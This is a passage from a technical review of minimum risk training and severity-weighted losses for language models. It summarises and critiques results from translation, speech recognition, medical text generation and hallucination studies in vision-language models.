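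The last column uses one minus BLEU as the cost, with a common adjustment for short sentences. BLEU counts matching word sequences, so an error in the first word removes only one match of each length, while an error in the middle of the sentence removes more. The slip therefore has a higher cost than the reversal, and training makes the reversed instruction more likely. Other sentences would give other results, since BLEU penalizes errors according to their position, regardless of their meaning.

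Unlike a weighted loss, MRT can directly lower the probability of falsehoods that the model makes up, because they can appear among the candidates it samples from the model during training. Researchers call this on-policy training. But most translation researchers have used BLEU as the cost, and most speech researchers have used word errors. Their experiments show whether training on expected cost works, but not whether it makes serious errors rarer.

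### Results in translation

Shen and colleagues got large gains in translation from Chinese to English, with BLEU rising from 33.73 to 40.93 on one test set. The gains were much smaller from English to French (29.88 to 31.30) and from English to German (16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest the difference arose because the Chinese data had four reference translations per sentence instead of one, and because English is less similar to Chinese than to French or German.

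Human evaluators also preferred the MRT translations. Two evaluators compared 100 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the MRT version in 54% and 53% of cases, and the version from likelihood training in 22% and 25%. Some of the corrected errors were serious. One source sentence described a delegation with two foreign policy assistants from the US Senate. After likelihood training alone, the model translated them as a single Chinese foreign office assistant, and after MRT it translated them correctly. BLEU doesn't measure severity, but a translation that matches the reference more closely often has fewer errors of every kind.

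Part of the BLEU gain from minimum risk training (MRT) can come from correcting the length of translations. Neubig (2016), in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a system for Japanese scientific papers with one minus BLEU as the cost. After likelihood training, one of the models produced translations only 90% as long as the references, which BLEU penalizes, and it scored 22.9. Adding a bonus for longer outputs during decoding raised the score to 24.7 without any further training. MRT without the bonus reached 25.7, with translations 97% as long as the references, so the bonus alone achieved nearly two-thirds of MRT's improvement.

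Training on a measure doesn't always produce the best score on that measure. Shen and colleagues trained a system on translation edit rate, which counts the changes needed to turn a translation into the reference. Its edit rate was 53.83, slightly worse than the 53.48 they got by training on BLEU. They think this may be because the training costs applied to single sentences, while the final scores covered a whole corpus.

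### Word errors in speech recognition

In older speech recognizers, a separate component called the acoustic model assigned each short slice of audio to a state, roughly a piece of a speech sound. Developers trained it first with log loss and then with state-level minimum Bayes risk, which lowers the expected number of slices assigned to the wrong state across many competing transcripts. This objective is closer to word error rate than log loss is, though it doesn't count word errors directly.

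When single networks that turn audio directly into text began to replace these systems, researchers could use the number of word errors as the cost. Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017) tested this at Google on about 15 million recorded voice searches in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. For each recording, they compared the word errors in a few candidate transcripts with the average for those candidates, then raised the probability of candidates with fewer errors than average and lowered the probability of those with more.

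Prabhavalkar and colleagues compared two ways of getting the candidate transcripts. With random samples, the expected number of word errors fell by about half, but the transcripts that the recognizer produced got worse. They suspect this happened because random samples include many unlikely transcripts that the recognizer's beam search would never consider. Taking candidates from beam search itself worked much better, and a list of the best four was about as good as a longer one. Training can therefore greatly reduce a model's expected cost without helping users, if the outputs they see come from a different decoding method than the training candidates did.

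The method also needed some of the original log loss to keep training stable, and the final systems gave it a weight of 0.01. For a network that can transcribe speech as it arrives, the word error rate fell from 7.3% to 6.7%, a relative drop of 8.2%. That matched a conventional recognizer trained with state-level minimum Bayes risk. For a network that processes the whole recording before transcribing it, the rate fell from 6.6% to 6.2%. All four rates were measured after a separate language model reranked the transcripts.

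Google researchers then combined the method with several other improvements. In *State-of-the-Art Speech Recognition with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, 2017), minimum word error rate training reduced the word error rate from 6.7% to 5.8%. This 13.4% relative reduction was the largest from any of the paper's four changes to the training procedure.

These single networks have generally gained less from training on word errors than the older systems did, though. One likely reason is that the older acoustic models first learned from one slice of audio at a time, using log loss, so the second stage was their first training on whole sentences. The newer networks learn to predict sentences from the start, which leaves less for a second stage to correct. Language models also learn from long passages from the start, so they may well gain less than the older speech systems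 did.

### Do the costs matter, or only the extra training?

A more basic objection is that the costs may contribute little to the gains. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English model with a simple policy gradient. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 when the reward was based on BLEU, and to 30.72 when they gave every output the same reward.

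Choshen and colleagues think both kinds of training mainly made tokens the model already favoured even more likely. With a constant reward, training raises the score of every token it samples. If a token has a probability of 0.9, nine draws in ten raise its score by 0.1 and the tenth lowers it by 0.9, so the average change is zero. But training rarely draws from the same context more than a handful of times, so in most contexts the likely token gets a few small increases and never the large decrease.

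If this explained all the gains, assigning higher costs to more severe errors would be useless. Training would only make a model that preferred "Always take these tablets with milk" more confident in that sentence, whatever cost the developers assigned to it.

Their simulations also suggested that training struggles to promote a token that the model initially ranks low. The simulations started with realistic probabilities over about 30,000 tokens and gave the highest reward to one target token. Within 100,000 steps, training made the target the most probable token only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability had hardly changed after a million steps, because the program almost never sampled it. In their real translation model, the correct token was outside the top three in about half of the cases where the model didn't already rank it first.

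MRT had much the same trouble with low-ranked tokens, though it sharpened the probabilities only slightly. It also can't learn from a constant reward, because every candidate's cost would then equal the average and no candidate would be pushed up or down. However, Choshen and colleagues proved that MRT doesn't minimize the true expected cost, because it calculates the weights within a small sample instead of over all possible outputs. In their example, a model's single parameter should settle at 0.25 but ends up near 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only from 0.5625 to about 0.560, so the flaw makes little practical difference in this case.

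Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments on two starting models. One was already trained on the German-to-English data that they used for training with the reward. The other was trained on a different collection, so it had more room to improve.

| Training | BLEU, same data | BLEU, new data |
|---|---|---|
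| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Simple policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient with the average reward subtracted | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| MRT with five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on the references | – | 29.38 |

No method improved translation much on familiar data, which may be why Choshen and colleagues saw no difference between real and constant rewards. On new data, the real reward raised BLEU by several points. The constant reward didn't raise it, even though it sharpened the probabilities more than MRT did, so sharpening alone can't explain the gains. Subtracting the average reward helped because it made below-average rewards negative, which let training lower the probability of bad translations as well as raise that of good ones.

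Kiegeland and Kreutzer answer the strongest version of the objection, but rare outputs remain a problem. They agree that these methods would fail with an untrained model, because none of its samples would earn a reward. Shen and colleagues added the reference to the candidates, which guarantees at least one good option but can make training unstable if the model gives that sentence a very low probability. A severity cost would be most useful when the model already produces both the dangerous sentence and a safe alternative fairly often.

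In the last row of the table, ordinary likelihood training on the references beat every reward method on the new data. The comparison is lopsided because the reward methods received only scores, never the references. Kiegeland and Kreutzer wanted to imitate a situation in which people rate translations but nobody writes better ones. Still, the result suggests that developers with good references should use them for likelihood training first and treat expected cost as a later refinement.

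### A hotel review that fits every reference

If costs change the model, a bad cost function can damage it. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models against several automatic metrics, including BLEURT.

An English-to-German model trained against BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model translated many different sentences into nearly the same garbled German hotel review, praising the location and helpful staff. It produced one version for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386. BLEURT gave this text high scores against almost any reference, including 0.87 against "123" and 0.90 against the single letter "a".

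Yan and colleagues traced the problem partly to the training data, which contained many hotel reviews, so the translation model could easily produce such text. They suspect that BLEURT's own training data had a similar bias. Training against BARTScore, another neural metric, led a German-to-English model to repeat the word "Mallorca". But training against BLEURT caused no collapse in any of the three directions into English, and training against COMET remained stable in all six directions.

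BLEURT had worked well in MBR decoding, which doesn't change the model and can choose a hotel review only if the model samples one. In MRT, one sampled review with a high score makes similar reviews more likely in the next round of samples, and those raise its probability further. Training can therefore amplify a flaw in the metric that would rarely matter in decoding.

Two changes prevented the collapse. The first was to make log loss 40% to 60% of the training objective, which kept the model close to real translations. The penalty in preference fine-tuning for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect. The second was to combine BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, a metric that compares the meanings of individual words. With either combination, the model again produced a different translation for almost every sentence. But Yan and colleagues judged the results with automatic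 metrics, and they point out that they would miss a flaw shared by all of the metrics.

Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET barely penalizes a wrong digit. A model trained to maximize its COMET score could therefore become more fluent but less reliable with numbers, while every neural metric improved. This would be harder to catch than a hotel review in place of a news report, which any reader would notice.

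### Training a model on the choices of MBR decoding

Developers can also combine the two approaches by using MBR decoding to choose good outputs and then training a model to produce them directly. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) sampled 256 translations of each sentence and kept the one with the highest average BLEURT score against the others. They used these translations as references for ordinary likelihood training, so the costs affect only which text the model learns from.

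On English-to-German translation, the original model had a COMET score of 57.79 with beam search and 59.35 with MBR decoding. Fine-tuning it on translations of 200,000 web sentences, selected from its own outputs, raised its beam search score to 59.94. Fine-tuning on about 30,000 human translations gave 60.95. The highest score, 63.51, came when Google's PaLM 2, a larger and stronger language model, supplied the translations. The selection step was essential when the model trained on its own translations, since fine-tuning on its beam search outputs lowered the score to 57.08.

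Finkelstein and colleagues also tried choosing candidates by quality estimation, which takes less compute. A metric scores each candidate against the source sentence, without pseudo-references. Professional translators marked errors in some of the resulting translations on the MQM scale. The average penalty was 1.42 for the original model and 1.18 after fine-tuning on human translations. A further round of fine-tuning lowered it to 1.10 with the model's own best outputs and to 1.09 with PaLM 2's. These averages don't show whether major errors became rarer.

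This method learns only from the winning translation. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also used the losing ones in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled between 8 and 32 translations per sentence, ranked them by their MBR scores under BLEURT, and used DPO to train the model on pairs of better and worse translations. This required no human comparisons. With beam search, the fine-tuned models usually did about as well as the original models with MBR decoding over 32 samples. One Chinese-to-English model's BLEURT score rose from 60.3 to 63.9, compared with 63.4 for the original model with MBR decoding.

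The results depended heavily on the strength of the DPO penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), BLEURT rose to 64.5, but BLEU fell from 16.4 to 9.9 and the outputs became repetitive. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.7), BLEURT still rose to 63.3 and BLEU stayed at 16.4. Yang and colleagues did not have people check the translations, so they could have missed a less obvious loss of accuracy.

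DPO ignores how much better one translation is than another, so a reversed instruction counts the same as a spelling mistake if each loses its comparison. Choosing the pairs carefully could restore some of the difference. If the ranking used severity costs, the worst of 32 translations would usually have a severe error, so training would concentrate on avoiding those errors. Yang and colleagues suggest adding specific penalties to the utility function to discourage unwanted behavior, but they didn't test this.

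Severity does appear in the utility functions of Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*. Their task is to find the errors in a finished translation and label each one as major or minor. A language model generates up to 256 possible sets of error marks, and MBR decoding picks the set that agrees best with the others. One of their utility functions gives each set a penalty of 5 points per major error and 1 per minor error, up to 25, and measures agreement as

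agreement = 1 − (difference between the two penalties) / 25

A set with a single minor error agrees with an empty set at 0.96, and a set with a single major error at 0.80. The standard measure for this task gives both zero, because it doesn't distinguish degrees of disagreement with an empty set. Lyu and colleagues replaced it with a softer version that also takes severity into account, and the chosen marks then matched those of human annotators more accurately. They then trained a model to make the same choices with greedy decoding, which avoids generating hundreds of candidates. This work improves error detection rather than translation itself, but MRT would need a fast and accurate measure of severity as its cost function.

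### Power outage reports

MRT has recently spread to structured documents. *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation* (Phan, Abebe and colleagues, September 2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model. American utilities report power cuts in many different formats, and the model converts these reports into a standard format that tags each piece of information, such as the number of customers affected. The training data were 1,000 pairs of original and standardized reports. For each original, the model sampled several complete reports, and the cost of each was one minus its BLEU score against the correct version.

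| Model | Accuracy of tags | Accuracy of text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.56% | 28.85% | 16.20% |
| After MRT | 87.17% | 50.73% | 68.95% |

The improvement is large, but the model was compared only with one that had no training on the task. Likelihood training on the same 1,000 pairs would also have taught the model the required tags, and might have done as well or better, as it did in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's test on new data. The experiment shows that MRT can teach a modern language model a new format, but not that expected cost was a better objective than log loss.

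The cost function also fits the task poorly. Phan and colleagues warn that a report can have perfect tags and still give the wrong number of customers or the wrong time for restoring power. But most of a standardized report consists of tags, so BLEU depends far more on them than on the few values that a repair crew needs. Their example report lists 742 customers without power, and changing that number to 7,420 would barely affect the cost. This may be one reason why the text was so much less accurate than the tags. A better cost function would be easy to write for this format, because a program could use the tags to find each number and time, then assign a higher cost to a wrong customer count than to a misplaced tag. Phan and colleagues leave the design of such costs to future work.

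## Does weighting training by error severity work?

Several research groups have put severity grades directly into training, and most report better results than with ordinary fine-tuning. But a grade usually comes with other information. A translator who marks "always" as a major error in a leaflet also shows which word is wrong, and that alone could help a model. To find out what severity adds, researchers would have to repeat the training with all errors weighted equally, then compare how many severe errors remain.

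### Learning from marked-up translations

Past WMT competitions are a ready source of graded errors, because professional translators have marked many of the entries on the MQM scale. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from others’ mistakes*, fine-tuned translation models at Google directly on these annotations. Their method, Training with Annotations, uses the ordinary log loss on the correct tokens before the first error, so the model learns to produce them. It ignores correct tokens after an error, because they continue a sentence that has already gone wrong. On the errors themselves it uses an unlikelihood loss, which falls as the marked words become less probable:

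loss on an error = −w log(1 − p(marked words))

Here p(marked words) is the probability of the whole marked phrase, the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight w follows the MQM scale, so a major error counts five times as much as a minor one. If a system wrote "Never take these tablet with milk", the model would learn to produce "Never take these" and to avoid "tablet" with a weight of 1. It would learn nothing from "with milk". If the system wrote "Always take these tablets with milk", the model would learn to avoid "Always" with a weight of 5 and would learn nothing from the rest.

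This can lower the probability of a token in the training text, which a non-negative weight on the log loss cannot do. It is also safer than a negative weight. The push weakens as the phrase's probability falls, and the loss can go no lower than zero, which it reaches when the probability is zero.

Scoring the phrase as a whole matters because a marked phrase often contains words that are fine. Suppose the source mentions Boston and the translation has "Los Angeles". The model gives "Los" a probability of 0.5, and "Angeles" a probability of 0.9 after "Los". An unlikelihood loss on each token separately would push their scores down by 0.5 and 0.9, so the model would mainly learn that "Angeles" should not follow "Los". With the loss on the whole phrase, the pushes are 0.41 and 0.08, so most of the correction falls on "Los", where the translation went wrong. A weight of 5 multiplies both pushes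 by five.

On English-to-German translation, the fine-tuned model had an average MetricX error score of 2.944, compared with 3.573 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.792 after DPO on pairs made from the same annotations. The Chinese-to-English results were closer.

These are useful gains, but the comparison changes several things at once. DPO learns which of two translations is better from data that don't mark where the worse one fails, and supervised fine-tuning cannot lower the probability of an error. Training with Annotations uses the location of each error, can lower the error's probability, and weights it by severity. The 2024 version of the paper reports no run in which major and minor errors had the same weight, so the weights may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had already fine-tuned translation models on error marks without severity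 grades in *Correct Me If You Can*.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the weights caused most of the improvement. If a phrase is always wrong in a given context, the loss is lowest when its probability is zero, whatever the weight. The weight changes the ideal probability only if the phrase is sometimes right in that context. For example, if annotators accept a phrase half the time and mark it as an error the other half, its ideal probability is 1/2 with a weight of 1 and 1/6 with a weight of 5. But a real model can't reach the ideal everywhere, so a larger weight may still help it remove major errors first.

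We can't tell from the average score whether it did. If we read MetricX's points as MQM points, the improvement over supervised fine-tuning is about 0.63 points per segment. That could mean one fewer major error in every eight segments, or two fewer minor errors in every three. MetricX was also trained on MQM annotations, so it may share their gaps. Kovacs and colleagues found that choosing translations with MetricX could increase accuracy errors.

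### Rewards for each word

Training with Annotations trains a model on mistakes that other systems made, and a mistake has little effect on training if the model would almost never have made it. On-policy training avoids this problem because the model learns from its own outputs. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) had the model translate a sentence, then used xCOMET to tag each word as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. They converted these tags into rewards with a severity map and trained the model on the rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model.

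The experiments tested five severity maps on English-to-French translation with NLLB, Meta's open translation model. The table shows the reward each map gives each kind of word and the resulting score on COMET22, a version of COMET. All five runs started from a model that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which scored 86.01.

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
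|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Positive version of MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Negative version of custom | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

The standard map represents the costs most directly, but training with it did no better than skipping the extra training. Only the custom map clearly helped. Ramos and colleagues conclude that smooth steps between rewards make learning more stable, and that a map with several levels is more informative than a binary one.

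The results can also be read less favourably. The penalty for a mistake is the reward the model loses by not producing a correct word. In the custom map, the penalty is 4 for a minor error, 6 for a major one and 7 for a critical one, so a critical error is penalised less than twice as heavily as a minor one, compared with 25 times as heavily in the standard map. The best results therefore came from a map that greatly reduces the difference between severe and trivial errors. But flatter penalties can't explain those results either. The binary map, which penalises all errors equally, didn't improve the model, and the positive version of MQM, with nearly equal penalties of 20, 24 and 25, made it worse.

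The maps differ in scale and sign as well as in how they weight severity. Adding the same number to every entry of a cost matrix changes no decisions, but here the model receives that number for every word and controls how many words it writes. Under the custom map, ten correct words earn 80 points, and adding two words tagged as critical errors raises the total to 82. Under the standard map, the total would fall from 0 to −50. Ramos and colleagues mention that long outputs can accumulate too much reward, and PPO's limit on updates helps against this. Still, the maps encourage different lengths, and these runs can't show how much of the gain came from that difference.

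Training with the standard map also failed to improve the score from xCOMET, which supplied the error tags. The score was 91.01, compared with 91.07 after ordinary fine-tuning. So the model seems to have learned very little from the costs, rather than learning to satisfy a bad cost function. This may be because rare penalties of 25 among long runs of zeros give a noisy signal. Even developers who know exactly how bad each error is may therefore need different numbers for training, which they would have to find by experiment.

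On English-to-German translation, the custom map improved larger models too. TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted for translation, rose from 72.18 to 74.66 on COMET22. On the English–French data, chrF fell from 67.59 to 60.07, although BLEU rose slightly. The fall was about as large with all five maps, so the severity grades did not cause it. Nothing similar happened in the German experiments. Since chrF is sensitive to altered names and numbers, someone should have checked those in the French translations.

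Two professional translators rated 200 English-to-German translations from each of several systems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| CPO, a variant of DPO | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| One reward per sentence | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| A reward for each word, by severity | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

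In the first human evaluation, both kinds of reward beat ordinary fine-tuning, but rewarding each word by severity was no better than giving the whole sentence one xCOMET score. Automatic metrics had shown a clear advantage for word-level rewards on the same test set (88.27 against 87.18 on COMET22). In a second evaluation, with TowerInstruct and a mix of short and long texts, people rated the word-level rewards higher, at 82.6 against 80.3, and the advantage was largest for long texts. This would be expected if the benefit came from knowing where the errors are, because a single score is a vague signal for a text of hundreds of words. Neither evaluation compared severity maps or counted severe errors.

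### Weighted answers to Arabic medical questions

The translation experiments change both the loss and the kind of data. A simpler approach keeps likelihood training but gives more weight to the loss on the examples that matter most. *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi, 2026) is the closest test of this in a language model.

Their data were 32,000 patients' questions in Arabic, each with an answer from a health professional. A separate classifier read each question and estimated the probability that the case was non-critical, neutral or critical. The weight for the whole answer was

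w = α × p(non-critical) + β × p(neutral) + γ × p(critical)

Alansary and colleagues tried three settings of α, β and γ: mild (0.75, 1 and 1.25), balanced (0.5, 1 and 1.5) and strong (0.25, 1 and 1.75). They fine-tuned ten small models with each setting and compared the results with those from the unweighted log loss.

All ten models scored highest with the balanced weights, often by a wide margin. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 57.96% with the unweighted loss and 66.86% with the balanced weights. AraGPT2-Medium rose from 60.14% to 67.18%, and Bloomz-560M from 63.65% to 65.52%. If severity weights can produce these gains, they are very efficient, because they need no human comparisons and hardly any extra computation.

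But the weights in the paper's own examples are far too similar to explain such gains. Because the three probabilities add up to one, the balanced formula simplifies to

w = 1 + 0.5 × (p(critical) − p(non-critical))

In the paper's example of a critical case, a patient asks how to deal with a lump in the neck and whether it needs surgery. The classifier gives this question a 36% chance of being critical and a 32% chance of being non-critical, so its weight is 1.02. The non-critical example, a question about inflamed gums from tooth decay, gets 28% and 37%, and a weight of 0.96. The loss on the neck question counts only about 7% more than the loss on the gum question. A third example, about turmeric and blood pressure, gets a weight of 0.97. Weights can range from 0.5 to 1.5, so other questions may have differed more.

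The pattern across settings is just as hard to explain. The formula uses 0.25 instead of 0.5 in the mild setting and 0.75 in the strong one, so the four kinds of training range from no emphasis on severity to the most emphasis.

| Training | Weight for neck lump | Weight for inflamed gums | AraGPT2-Medium | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1 | 1 | 60.14% | 57.96% |
| Mild | 1.01 | 0.98 | 60.48% | 58.68% |
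| Balanced | 1.02 | 0.96 | 67.18% | 66.86% |
| Strong | 1.03 | 0.93 | 60.55% | 65.15% |

For AraGPT2-Medium, going from mild to balanced changes these weights by 1 to 2 percentage points and raises the score by nearly 7 points. Going from balanced to strong changes them by about as much again and loses almost all of the gain. A smooth change in the weights should not make the score rise and fall this sharply. Something else probably differed between the runs, though it is hard to say what. Besides the weights, the paper's formulas differ in that the unweighted loss sums the losses over an answer's tokens, while the weighted loss averages them, so long answers count for less. If the code followed the formulas, this would affect the comparison with the unweighted loss, but it would not explain the jump from mild to balanced, since both use the average.

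Alansary and colleagues suggest that weights help small models most, because they direct limited capacity to the cases that matter. That fits the theory, but Qwen2.5-0.5B and Bloomz-560M are almost the same size, and one gained 8.9 points while the other gained 1.9.

Even with reliable scores, the design would not test whether a model can learn which mistakes matter. The severity grade describes the patient's question, so it is a context weight, which leaves the ideal model unchanged and can only influence where an imperfect model makes its errors. Every token in the answer about the neck lump gets the weight 1.02. The answer about turmeric tells the patient that it lowers blood pressure and does not raise it. Someone with high blood pressure could act on a reversal of that answer, yet the reversal would count for slightly less than a harmless slip in the answer about the neck lump.

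The grades are also unreliable, since the classifier was right about 52% of the time. Always answering "non-critical" might do nearly as well, because the classifier gave that label to 46% of the questions. Alansary and colleagues used the probabilities instead of the labels to reduce the effect of such mistakes. This is sensible, but it also pulls the weights towards 1.

Finally, they did not score critical cases separately. The paper gives one percentage per model and setting, covering all questions, and does not name the measure or give a margin of error. The study therefore provides almost no evidence that dangerous answers became more or less common.

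A better design would attach the weight to the mistake itself. *RadHiera* (2025) does this for a model that writes radiology reports. Its reward compares the diagnoses in the model's concluding section with those in the reference report, and gives more weight to critical conditions such as a collapsed lung. Missing a collapsed lung therefore lowers the reward more than missing a minor finding, wherever the mistake occurs. The model is also trained with rewards for language, clinical accuracy and report structure, so the effect of this reward would have to be measured separately.

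### Severity in preference pairs

Researchers working on image description have tried adding error severity to DPO, which otherwise ignores it. Vision-language models, which reply in text to an image and a question, often mention things that are not in the picture.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, trained a model to find such errors sentence by sentence and grade them. A minor error, with 1 point, concerns a small detail. A moderate one, with 2 points, is noticeable but leaves the scene understandable, and a major one, with 3 points, fundamentally changes what the reader thinks the picture shows. Another model rewrote each faulty answer without the errors, so that the rewrite became the preferred answer y⁺ and the original became the rejected answer y⁻. The severity S of the rejected answer is the average over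 its sentences, with 0 for a correct sentence, and it multiplies one term of the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − S × β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] )

At the start of training, both logarithms are zero. An answer with S = 3 then gets pushed down three times as hard as in ordinary DPO, while the push on the preferred answer is unchanged.

Averaging over sentences keeps long answers from scoring high just because they are long, but it also dilutes serious errors. A ten-sentence description with one invented person, the worst kind of error on the scale, has an S of 0.3. A two-sentence answer with a minor error in each sentence has an S of 1, so training pushes it down more than three times as hard. Training pushes the long description down even less than ordinary DPO would.

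Xiao and colleagues compared training with and without severity weights on the same pairs, which the translation studies did not do. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight vision-language model, and measured how often its answers to two benchmarks, Object HalBench and AMBER, contained hallucinations. GPT-4V also graded the severity of the hallucinations from 0 to 3.

| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER | Average severity |
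|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on rewrites made without finding the errors first | 42.1% | 32.4% | 0.79 |
| DPO on rewrites that correct the errors found | 6.7% | 15.5% | 0.65 |
| The same, with severity weights | 5.3% | 13.4% | 0.60 |

Finding the errors accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The severity weights add a little more, but they don't seem to reduce severe errors in particular. They reduced the hallucination rates by 21% and 14% but average severity by only 8%. If they mainly removed major errors, average severity should have fallen more than the hallucination rates. This is only a hint, because the severity grades come from one AI judge and may cover different answers, but it is the most direct measurement in any of these studies.

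Severity and error rate can change independently, because serious errors are often of a different kind from minor ones. In ERRORQUAKE, Wang found that 71% of low-severity errors were failures to retrieve the right fact, while 39% of high-severity errors were fabrications. A method that made models better at retrieving facts could therefore cut the error rate a lot but leave most of the fabrications in place.

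### Severity as stubbornness

*Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of the same form but defines severity very differently. The researchers show the model one of its own faulty sentences and ask whether it contains a hallucination. The sentence scores 0.5 if the model recognizes the error, 1 if the model recognizes it only after reading an explanation from GPT-4V, and 1.5 if the model still misses it. They multiply this by a second score, which is 1 for one type of error, rises by 0.5 for each further type, and is multiplied by 1.2 if the sentence gets an object wrong.

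In one example, the model wrote that a child was sitting behind a woman when two children were sitting next to her. The number and position were both wrong and the model didn't notice, so the error scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A wrong car colour that the model did notice scores 0.5. By the same rule, an invented person would score 0.6 if the model recognized the mistake when asked, while a wrong flower colour that it never recognized would score 1.5. The score measures how persistent an error is, which may be a good guide to where a model needs more training but has little to do with harm.

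Xu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. LLaVA-1.5 invented objects in 47.3% of its descriptions before training and in 6.1% after ordinary DPO on 5,000 random images. Choosing images that the model described unreliably, instead of random ones, lowered the share to 5.6%, and adding the weights lowered it to 4.5%. Making the model attend more to the image regions behind its worst errors lowered it to 4.1%. Ordinary DPO removed most of the hallucinations, and the weights again helped somewhat.

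Two quite different definitions of severity thus gave similar gains, so perhaps neither definition matters much. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, offer another possible explanation. They found that rejected answers dominate the ordinary DPO loss, which makes it worse at raising the probability of preferred answers. Limiting the influence of rejected answers gave better results. A severity weight below 1 has a similar effect. Such weights may have been common in both studies, since Xiao and colleagues include correct sentences in their average and Xu and colleagues give 0.5 to every simple error that the model recognizes.

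Shuffling the weights among the pairs would test whether severity causes the gains. The overall balance between preferred and rejected answers would stay the same, but the weights would no longer reflect severity. If the gains remained, severity would not be their cause. Neither study reports such a test.

### A weight or a margin?

Another way to use severity in DPO is to require a wider gap between the two answers when the rejected one is worse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the general form, which goes back to two methods from 2024 called ODPO and SimPO:

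loss = −log σ(reward of y⁺ − reward of y⁻ − margin)

Adding a margin to DPO can make training reflect how much better one answer is than another. In DPO, the reward of an answer is β log(p/p₀), where p is its probability under the model being trained and p₀ is its probability under the reference model. Once the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, the gradient with respect to that difference is 12% of its maximum in ordinary DPO but 50% with a margin of 2, so training with the margin keeps separating the two answers more strongly.

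Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, compared ordinary DPO, the weighted loss of Xiao and colleagues, and a severity margin. Their margin version is

loss = −log σ( β × (Δ − 0.5 × S/3) )

where Δ is the gap between the answers before multiplying by β, which was 0.1, and S is the average grade of the errors in the rejected answer, from 1 to 3.

The two methods behave in almost opposite ways as training goes on. The next table gives the push on the rejected answer, as a multiple of β, at the start of training and after training has lowered that answer's reward by 1 without changing the preferred answer's reward.

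| Loss | At the start | After the reward has fallen by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Severity weight of 3 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| Severity margin for a major error | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The weight makes training push much harder at first, but it also multiplies the progress already made, so an answer with S = 3 needs only a third of the fall in log-probability that an answer with S = 1 needs to reach the same loss. That is backwards if the aim is to make severe errors especially rare in the finished model. A margin requires a larger gap for a worse error, which is closer to that aim, but this one is far too small to matter. After multiplication by β, it shifts the gap by 0.017 for a minor error and 0.050 for a major one, so at the start of training the push against a major error is less than 2% stronger than against a minor one.

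Alqahtani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on up to 8,386 of the pairs released by Xiao and colleagues. Ordinary DPO and the weighted loss used the same pairs. For the margin runs, two AI judges first checked the pairs, and another model repaired some of the preferred answers that both judges had rejected. The judges received only written instructions in one run and also saw two worked examples in the other.

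| Training | Object HalBench | AMBER hallucinations | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.00 | 35.90 | 51.70 |
| Ordinary DPO | 37.67 | 25.20 | 49.90 |
| Severity weights | 38.00 | 25.10 | 50.00 |
| Severity margin, judges without examples | 36.00 | 25.50 | 49.60 |
| Severity margin, judges with examples | 40.33 | 26.90 | 50.40 |

Training on the same pairs with severity weights made practically no difference, with results 0.33 points worse than ordinary DPO on one benchmark and 0.10 better on the other. The small advantage that Xiao and colleagues found did not appear here, though the training setup was different and hallucinations remained far more common.

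On Object HalBench, the best and worst of the trained models both used the margin. The two margin runs used the same loss, so the 4.33-point gap between them must come from their different training pairs or from chance. That gap is more than twice the 1.67 points by which the better run beat ordinary DPO. Alqahtani and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the effect of the margin from that of checking and repairing the data, and they trained each model only once. Severity may still be worth adding through a larger margin, which nobody in these studies tried.

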